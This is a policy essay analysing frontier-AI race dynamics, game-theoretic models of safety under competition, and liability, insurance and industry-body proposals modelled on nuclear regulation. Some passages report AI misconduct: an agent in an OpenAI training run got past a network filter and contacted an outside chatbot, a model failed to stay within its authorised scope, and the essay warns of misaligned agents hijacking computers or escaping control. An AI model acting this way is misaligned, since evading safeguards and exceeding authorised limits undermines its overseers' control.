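Evaluators also need somebody to act on what they find. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but the judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape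 from its developer's control. Careless testing alone would not meet that standard. An industry body could penalize such lapses without going to court if its members had agreed to the penalties.

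## Does the race for the lead outweigh the shared risk?

An industry body can penalise careless testing only if its members accept the penalties, and a developer that expects to win the AI race has a reason to refuse them. The earlier model included a competitive gain from cutting corners, which cancelled out once every firm followed the rules. But rules that bind every firm can still cause the leader to lose its position.

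### Adding a prize to the model

Let W be the value of winning the race, and let Δ be the fall in a firm's chance of winning once binding rules apply to everyone. The firm now accepts the rules only if

(p − q)·D·[1 + (n − 1)·s] > c + Δ·W

With five firms and a spillover of 0.5, each firm's benefit from the rules was $600 million a year and care cost $500 million, so the firms narrowly wanted the rules. Suppose that W, the value of winning the race, is $1 trillion and that the rules lower the leader's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. The leader then gives up $10 billion in expected winnings, plus the $500 million cost of care, for a benefit of $600 million. It would accept the rules only if they lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.01 percentage points.

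If D is $500 billion instead of $10 billion, the benefit is $30 billion and the leader now accepts the rules. The leader breaks even if an accident costs $175 billion and the rules bring benefits for only one year. If the race lasts three years, the break-even cost falls to about $64 billion, because the leader loses its chance only once but benefits from fewer accidents every year.

Amodei's own warnings put the harm to society in that range, but not necessarily D, which includes only what the developer and its owners lose. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage to others affects the leader's decision only if somebody makes the developer pay for it.

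Some accidents might also end the race. If each of the five firms has an equal chance of the $1 trillion prize, an accident at any of them that shuts down the industry costs each firm $200 billion in expected winnings. If all five take care, the yearly chance of such an accident falls by about 10 percentage points, which is worth $20 billion a year to each firm. So a larger prize also gives firms more to lose from an accident, provided that the accident could take the prize away.

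The form of a rule also affects Δ. A rule that delays every developer by six weeks leaves the leader about as far ahead as before. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. If the winner is certain to be one of the five, the leader's rivals gain whatever chance of winning it loses, so they have a reason to support a ceiling that the leader opposes.

### Why competitors who share a disaster still cut corners

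*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

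A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. These assumptions make shared fate complete, because a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

The teams cut corners anyway. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, but the team's own risk matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

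s = μ/(e·n)

and the teams take full precautions if μ is at least e·n. A larger n makes each team less likely to win, so its own carelessness costs it less, and safety falls. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, which means that the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
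|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, information about teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close second cuts precautions to stay ahead. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk a lot. With five teams that have no information about capabilities, an enmity level (e) of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

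Extra teams usually add danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and his co-writers still think encouraging teams to merge would help most.

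This counts against premise 2 of the shared-fate argument, that there should be many firms. Having more firms can increase each one's benefit from an enforced rule, as in the earlier model, but it can also make each one behave worse if the rule fails.

A small laboratory game gives some support to the idea that weak competitors gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of the game ending in each round after that. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Their stakes were tiny compared with a real company's, and a company has boards, lawyers and engineers who may object to unsafe choices.

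### When the shared risk is large enough

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. Real developers can watch a rival and change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

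Suppose racing at full speed would raise two firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. "Pacing", or moving only as fast as safety research, would raise their profits by 5 percent a year. If the firms start level, they are therefore better off pacing together when the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to a loss of more than 5 percent a year.

But the firms may not settle on a pace that suits them both. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and can't keep racing forever when it is high. In between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself. Each firm may race because it expects the other to, although both would prefer to hold back. Even with modest penalties, an industry body could help here by giving each firm confidence that the other will hold back.

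Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's result seems to contradict this because the teams in that model can only use information to judge how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect and answer a breach. If outside evaluators confirmed that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how capable its models are, the rivals might be able to detect a breach without much of the danger in Armstrong's model.

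In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize. His model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering for AI research and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. In it, three racing labs finish this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47 percent.

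Each lab weighs another month of delay against the resulting reduction in cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab acting alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. About 0.075 of that comes from competition for the prize, and only 0.005 arises because the lab ignores the risk it imposes on others.

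These numbers illustrate the argument but can't settle it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the competition to produce the assumed speed. The share of the risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the risk that its own research creates, the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. Each force makes the other worse, so it may be misleading to ask which one matters more.

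Two of Gan's other results are relevant to industry bodies. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. Rules that require more safety work without limiting speed also lose some of their effect. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed, not to slow the race.

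### Does the first developer win everything?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the common view that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest. So far, leads have been short. In late November, Amodei wrote that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, so he had some reason to make leads sound short, but others' estimates are similar.

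The lead also seems to have moved around. Investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time in May 2026. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on one index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals. But one index is weak evidence of overall capability. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled away from everyone else in revenue and benchmark scores, and that the others will struggle to catch up. Even if he is right, two companies share the lead and neither has won it.

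Anthropic's revenue also suggests that a lead brings in money only while it lasts. Most of that revenue comes from its newest models, so customers apparently switch to new models very quickly, and they could presumably switch to a competitor's just as easily.

But a race can be dangerous even without a single winner. Trout says frontier developers are in an "existential" race for market share, where the threat is falling behind. According to Thomas, a company that spends more on safety could release its models later, lose customers, and then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing its next model needs. For such a company, W is the value of staying in business, so even a small Δ could outweigh the benefit of common rules.

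The best argument for a permanent winner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own code, design and training, then builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei doesn't think today's AI can fully do this, but he thinks it might be able to soon. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

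Faster research alone doesn't make a lead permanent. If a developer is three months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research, in the next three months it does work that would have taken six. Its rival then reaches the same point and speeds up too, so the rival is still three months behind, although the gap in capability has doubled. The lead would become permanent only if the rival couldn't follow the same path, or if the leader used those three months to do something irreversible, such as taking most of the customers and computing power. Nobody has yet shown that a lead of a few months would allow this, but a developer that believes it would may act as if the race is winner-take-all.

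### When the race came first

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In a statement quoted by Thomas, the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This comes close to making the prize condition company policy, because Anthropic would pause only when pausing was unlikely to make it lose the race.

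Thomas's argument that competition left Anthropic no choice is too strong, since the company delayed a model on its own nine months later. His other example is OpenAI, which responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety tests before release. There was no shared rule for either company to break, but both cases show that a company's own rules can weaken when its rivals don't follow them.

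Companies also kept releasing products while they talked about slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before it listed its shares in November. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic had already decided to postpone its next training run.

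### When developers slowed down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They didn't ask their own employers to stop, which fits a race where everyone would like to slow down but nobody wants to be the first to do so.

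The first pauses followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He added that the companies had no formal agreement and that the White House planned to vet new models, so they may have been slowing down partly for officials.

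On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI matched the part that slows a developer least, since a company can give evaluators access without slowing down.

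OpenAI made larger sacrifices later that month. After an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

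These are real sacrifices, but they aren't good evidence of shared fate. OpenAI paused after incidents involving its own agents, and it had a commercial reason not to sell an agent that ignores its limits. In the model, a firm that expects a large enough loss from its own accidents will take care whether or not its rivals suffer. The shared-fate argument also predicts that Anthropic or Google would press OpenAI to stop, and there is no public evidence that either did.

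Anthropic's next step is harder to explain as a reaction to its own accident. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making the next one more capable until 14 days after training it.

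Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. In his calibration, a lab tied with two rivals would lower its chance of winning from 33 to about 31 percent, a loss worth about $23 billion if the prize is $1 trillion. That would be around 1.5 percent of the roughly $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it listed. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

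Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches notes that they saw neither the original start date nor the plan, and that the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine, but rivals deciding whether to match it have only Anthropic's word for how long it lasts.

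Labs may also lose less by slowing down than the prize model implies. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports an argument by Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, that slower development would help the labs because each new model costs so much more than the last. A company that saves billions by waiting has a reason to want its rivals to wait too, whatever it thinks about safety. That could help an agreement last, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that the companies are behaving like a cartel.

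### Competing on safety

Amodei believes that competition can promote safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he asks those who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer can attract talent by being careful, and its rivals will copy it without any industry body.

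The main evidence is Amodei's account of his own company. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with his account, but OpenAI made it during a public controversy, when refusing would have looked bad. Amodei also admits that the approach works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The approach probably works better for practices that a company can easily copy than for delays, which give rivals an opportunity.

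OpenAI's own proposals deal with delay more directly. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), Pachocki suggested in November that leading developers agree not to push their models past a set score until they can monitor them well enough. The score would be "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He concedes that reasoning techniques can improve a model without changing its score, and UA.News adds that laboratories calculate it differently. He did not propose an initial threshold, and no company has signed an agreement. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but they didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

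A perplexity limit would stop the leader first, and Amodei's proposed speed limit could also hold the leader back first. He wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, a follower could use the wait to close most of a few months' lead. A leader would have good reason to insist that the wait apply to everyone near the frontier.

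### China and the White House

The firms in the prize model compete only with one another, so one firm's loss is another's gain. If a competitor isn't bound by the rules, all the firms that follow them can lose the prize to it. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips alongside any slowdown.

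President Trump made the same argument against any slowdown. Le360 reports that after Amodei's September essay, Trump and several of his allies repeated that they didn't want to constrain the industry, officially because China might take the lead. Trump called the warnings about AI's dangers hoaxes. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is the winner-take-all assumption. David Sacks told worried companies to slow down by themselves. In the prize model, slowing down alone is a company's worst option, because it would take the full loss from falling behind without reducing the risk from its rivals.

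*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Governments competing for national power can therefore have the same problem as companies. By Alberto's second-hand account, China's leadership was no more welcoming and dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments did agree in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help each side check the other's claims but doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

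It is uncertain whether China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and train on similar data more cheaply. If American developers held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might stay about the same. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

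The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which is hard to measure. It also works better for delayed releases than for slower research, and a delayed release doesn't stop a developer from building more dangerous models in private. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. An American industry body could perhaps slow its members for several months without losing the lead to China, but it couldn't deliver a slowdown of many years without Chinese cooperation.

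## Can law or insurance create a shared stake?

If AI developers don't lose enough from one another's accidents, a law could make them lose more. American nuclear plant owners are already subject to such a law, in addition to the peer inspections they set up themselves. Proposals for AI would impose something similar on developers but differ on who should pay and when.

### One owner's bill for another owner's accident

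Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the nuclear industry started. Trout writes that utilities had largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, so the Act required insurance and limited what an owner could owe the public after an accident. Plant owners now provide most of the money for compensation by paying for one another's accidents.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the public's claims exceed that, the owners split the excess equally among all 95 reactors in the pool, however well each is run, up to about $158 million per reactor. This shared layer provides about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can bring the total, including the site's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider further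 relief. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shared layer as self-insurance by the industry.

The note on *Commitments and Contingencies* in Constellation Energy's *Form 10-K* for 2025 puts the company's largest possible charge for one accident at about $3.5 billion, of which at most $520 million can fall due in one year. That corresponds to owning about 21 reactors. If an accident at another company's plant did $5 billion of damage to the public, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, leaving $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. Constellation would owe about $1 billion over two years. The company that had the accident would owe the same amount per reactor, but it would probably lose its plant as well.

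The government has ways to collect this money. Under eCFR's *Title 10* (2026), every owner must prove each year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a legal claim on its property. It can then suspend the licence of an owner that could repay but doesn't. The law also requires the NRC to adjust the charge for inflation at least every five years, and NRC (2023) raised the maximum from about $131 million per reactor to the present figure.

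This liability alone probably didn't make the owners police one another. The rules on guaranteeing the payments date from January 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, when the owners still had little to do with one another. The sums were presumably much smaller then, since insurers offered only $140 million of cover for a site. The accident didn't lead to a shared charge, because the insurers paid out only about $71 million. Thomas notes that the industry created its inspection body, INPO, after regulation and insurance had failed to prevent the accident.

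### Why an insurer owned by its customers inspects them

Price-Anderson gives an owner a reason to worry about other plants but no way to see how they are run. NEIL, an insurer, helps by requiring owners to belong to INPO. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of insurance for damage to the owner's own site, and NEIL is the only company that sells it.

NEIL is a mutual, owned by its customers. When claims are low, it returns money to them. Constellation received $44 million for 2024 and expected $114 million for 2025. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge its members extra, although it has never done so. Constellation's share could be up to about $297 million a year. A bad enough accident at another company's plant could therefore leave Constellation about $411 million worse off than in a year like 2025. Members share both the losses from one another's carelessness and the savings when everyone is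 careful, so they have a reason to want a strict inspector.

Trout reports that scholars generally find mutual insurers better than investor-owned ones at preventing losses. Fellow members know the business, so they are harder to mislead, and enforcing rules through peer pressure takes little effort. Large American law firms own mutual insurers together even though they compete for clients, so rivalry doesn't rule out the arrangement.

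Ownership can't be the whole explanation, though. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the $500 million policies, belongs to ordinary insurance companies, yet it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on the results. Trout attributes this partly to its monopoly. An insurer with competitors may spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper insurer.

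A compensation fund's effect on safety also depends on how it raises money. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets its main income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. The fund compensates victims, but it inspects nobody, and a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects such funds to do the least to prevent accidents.

### Making AI developers pay for one another

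*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), written by a law student, proposes the closest AI equivalent of Price-Anderson. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman based the proposal on the state funds that use surviving insurers' money to pay a failed insurer's policyholders.

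Friedman expects this exposure to change how developers treat one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems, or form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. A developer now has little reason to give away a good safety tool, because competitors can copy it and it is hard to sell. If a competitor's catastrophe could cost it billions, the developer would protect its own money by giving the tool away.

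Trout would start with insurance, requiring by law that a few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. A subsidiary that insures only its parent would not count, because it would do little to restrain the developer. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks few would offer more than $500 million voluntarily. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers didn't. He prefers the mutual because it would cost its members less and could borrow their engineers as inspectors.

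The earlier model shows how much each scheme would add to the spillover s, the share of a firm's accident loss that each rival also suffers. Suppose that five developers can each pay at most $50 billion and one of them does $100 billion of harm to the public. As before, taking care lowers each firm's yearly risk by 2 percentage points. Suppose too that a mutual recovers from its four surviving members whatever it pays out.

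| Arrangement | Firm at fault pays | Each rival pays | Unpaid harm | s | Yearly benefit to each firm if all take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 billion | Nothing | $50 billion | 0 | $1 billion |
| Mutual with $2 billion of cover | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $48 billion | 0.01 | $1.04 billion |
| Mutual with $20 billion of cover | $50 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion | 0.1 | $1.4 billion |
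| Friedman's liability | $50 billion | $12.5 billion | Nothing | 0.25 | $2 billion |

Friedman's scheme doubles what each firm gains from binding rules, because the firms together now pay for all the harm. But a firm that takes care alone still gains only $1 billion a year in every row, since it can't lose more than $50 billion. So the scheme gives developers a reason to accept an inspector but no extra reason to take care without one.

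Friedman's scheme also leaves s at zero when the firm at fault can pay for the harm, even if that harm is $10 billion. The largest developers have become much richer since he wrote, so an accident would have to be enormous before their competitors owed anything. None of the 2026 incidents was nearly large enough.

Friedman considers a lower trigger, partly because bankrupting a developer might pass its staff and technology to less careful owners. But a lower trigger creates another form of moral hazard, because it weakens the firm's own incentive to be careful. If competitors paid everything above $1 billion, a firm that risked a $10 billion accident would gain $20 million a year from its own care, down from $200 million. Friedman suggests treating the competitors' payments as loans that the firm must repay, and denying the firm government grants and legal protections. He also argues that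 competitors who fear recklessness will police one another harder, which is plausible only if they have a way to do it.

The $2 billion mutual hardly changes s, because insurance mostly divides up a loss that the firm would have paid anyway. Its premiums wouldn't slow a large developer much either. Even at 10 percent of the cover, they would be $200 million a year, about what Anthropic takes in each day. The insurer's influence would come from its power to refuse cover to a developer that ignored its inspectors, since the developer could not legally operate without cover. Trout's proposal is therefore closer to compulsory inspection than to shared fate.

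It also isn't clear that making developers pay for more harm would change their behaviour much. Trout's earlier work treated their inability to pay for a disaster as the main problem, but he now thinks the race and overconfidence matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The race model supports this doubt, because the rules cost the leader $10 billion in expected winnings and Friedman's scheme raises the rules' yearly benefit to only $2 billion. If only one year's benefit counts, the harm would have to exceed $500 billion before the leader accepted the rules, and the five firms would have to be able to pay for it.

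### Losing protection together

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to check that member companies meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. Members would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, but they could lose that protection.

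If one member of a body had a safety lapse, the government could withdraw the body's licence, and every other member might then lose its protection too. Thomas explains that this collective punishment is meant to stop the bodies from competing on leniency, since a company would want to join one strict enough to keep its licence.

The spillover depends on what the protection is worth. If it saves each member $1 billion and the firm at fault loses $50 billion, s is only 0.02. s would be close to zero if members could quickly join another body, and zero for developers that belonged to a different one. The protection also reduces what a firm loses from its own failures to prevent misuse, so the inspections need to make up for weaker liability.

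Ball's scheme therefore weakens Friedman's, which has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. Ball's scheme also faces political resistance, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that AI companies should not be exempt from liability.

According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a related system in Connecticut's new AI law lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers usually choose and pay their own verifiers under such plans, which gives them a reason to be lenient. It prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money. Collective loss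 of protection also addresses this problem, but only if the members notice that their verifier has become too lenient.

### Too few firms and too much damage

Price-Anderson divides its bill among 95 reactors, while an AI scheme might have five companies. Having fewer companies isn't much of a problem for a loss on the scale Price-Anderson covers. Five developers sharing $15 billion would owe $3 billion each, less than three weeks of Anthropic's recent revenue. A larger share also gives each company more reason to watch the others.

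Having few firms becomes dangerous when losses are much larger. The five companies in the table can pay $250 billion between them. If one of them did $300 billion of harm, the bill would bankrupt all five, including any that had been careful. They could probably pay even less after an AI catastrophe, because it would lower the value of every AI company. A government might prefer to rescue them, and a company that expected a rescue would have less reason to police the others. The nuclear rules reduce this danger by limiting what an owner owes in one year. AI rules could do the same, though victims would wait longer for their money.

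Some losses are too large for any insurance pool to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he warns that an AI system could help someone release something worse. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to support their other policies.

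Trout replies that insurance doesn't have to cover the worst case to be useful. Beyond some level of damage, a bigger bill probably doesn't make companies more careful, and precautions against a large catastrophe may also prevent a larger one. For losses that no insurer can cover, he has suggested that the government sell insurance and charge riskier developers more. The premiums would work like a tax on risk and could pay for safety research. This is reasonable for harms that money can repair, but Thomas argues that regulators must act before a model's release to prevent irreversible harms, since courts can only examine them afterwards.

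### Pricing without accidents

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI cover. The operator of a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2 percent of the limit.

Trout examined how insurers had coped with other rare disasters and found that they did fairly well when they knew about a danger, even with little data on it. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers as a group paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 without much trouble, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. He concludes that insurers can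 handle a risk they have identified, so he wants the law to make them look systematically for new AI dangers. AI developers have already warned of several.

Pricing one company's risk correctly is harder than pricing the whole industry's. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, expect insurers to rely on crude measures such as a developer's size. Trout accepts much of this but argues that basing premiums on size would still make a company pay for expanding quickly, and that insurers can require particular precautions whatever they charge.

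Friedman's formula has the same weakness. He says a safer company would owe less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a company is, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would owe as much as before. To reward care, somebody would have to inspect and grade the companies, as INPO does for NEIL.

### Paying for what you couldn't see

A developer might fairly object to paying for an accident in a rival's laboratory it had no right to enter. Friedman replies that the threat of payment would lead companies to negotiate audits. But a company that expected its competitors to cover its losses might refuse to be audited, and they could neither expel it nor stop being liable for it. Nuclear owners are liable too, but a regulator can enter any plant and an insurer requires them to join INPO. In Ball's scheme, a worried member could at least move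 to a stricter body.

Some outsiders would be beyond the reach of any scheme. An American law might make American developers pay for an accident caused by a Chinese company's open model, even though they could not inspect the company and nobody could collect a share from it. Excluding accidents caused by foreign developers would be fairer, but American developers would then have no new stake in what those developers did.

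Collective punishment could also encourage secrecy. If reporting a rival's lapse could end legal protection for every member, members might prefer to keep quiet, as nuclear plant owners did when they pressed for a settlement in the Three Mile Island lawsuit. Ball's scheme seems the most likely to encourage such secrecy, because the government can act on a lapse that has hurt nobody. Under Friedman's scheme, only actual damage triggers payment, so reporting a near miss costs competitors nothing directly, although it might help somebody sue later.

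Insurance could strengthen or weaken a shared stake in safety. An insurer can refuse to pay a customer that hid an incident, but critics cited by Trout have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information that could be used in court. Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer might want to keep the industry's standards low. Where courts judge negligence against common practice, one company's improvements make the others easier to sue. His remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so an insurer could save money only by preventing harm.

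Thomas thinks schemes like these end up recreating an SRO. Companies that shared liability would bargain over rules and inspections, but without public input or an agency that could reject the result. In Ball's scheme, a body with only a few members would put little pressure on any of them, because few other companies would suffer from one member's lapse. Thomas says the remedy is a minimum membership. That would bring Ball's bodies close to an SRO, but without its public rulemaking or an agency that can set standards before something goes wrong.

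Thomas is promoting an SRO, but the answers to the objections mostly support him. Each scheme needs inspectors with a right of entry and penalties that a company can't escape by leaving if it is to reward care, check competitors and discourage secrecy. The liability schemes would still be useful alongside an SRO. Securities brokers have an SRO but little reason to care about one another's failures, and its enforcement is mediocre. Liability could give the members of an AI SRO a reason to use its powers.

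### Compulsion without shared fate

Under Thomas's own plan, Congress would make developers join an industry body overseen by a government agency, so the plan doesn't depend on developers fearing one another's accidents. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. In his example, the developer of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to run additional safety tests before release. If it released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court to suspend the model.

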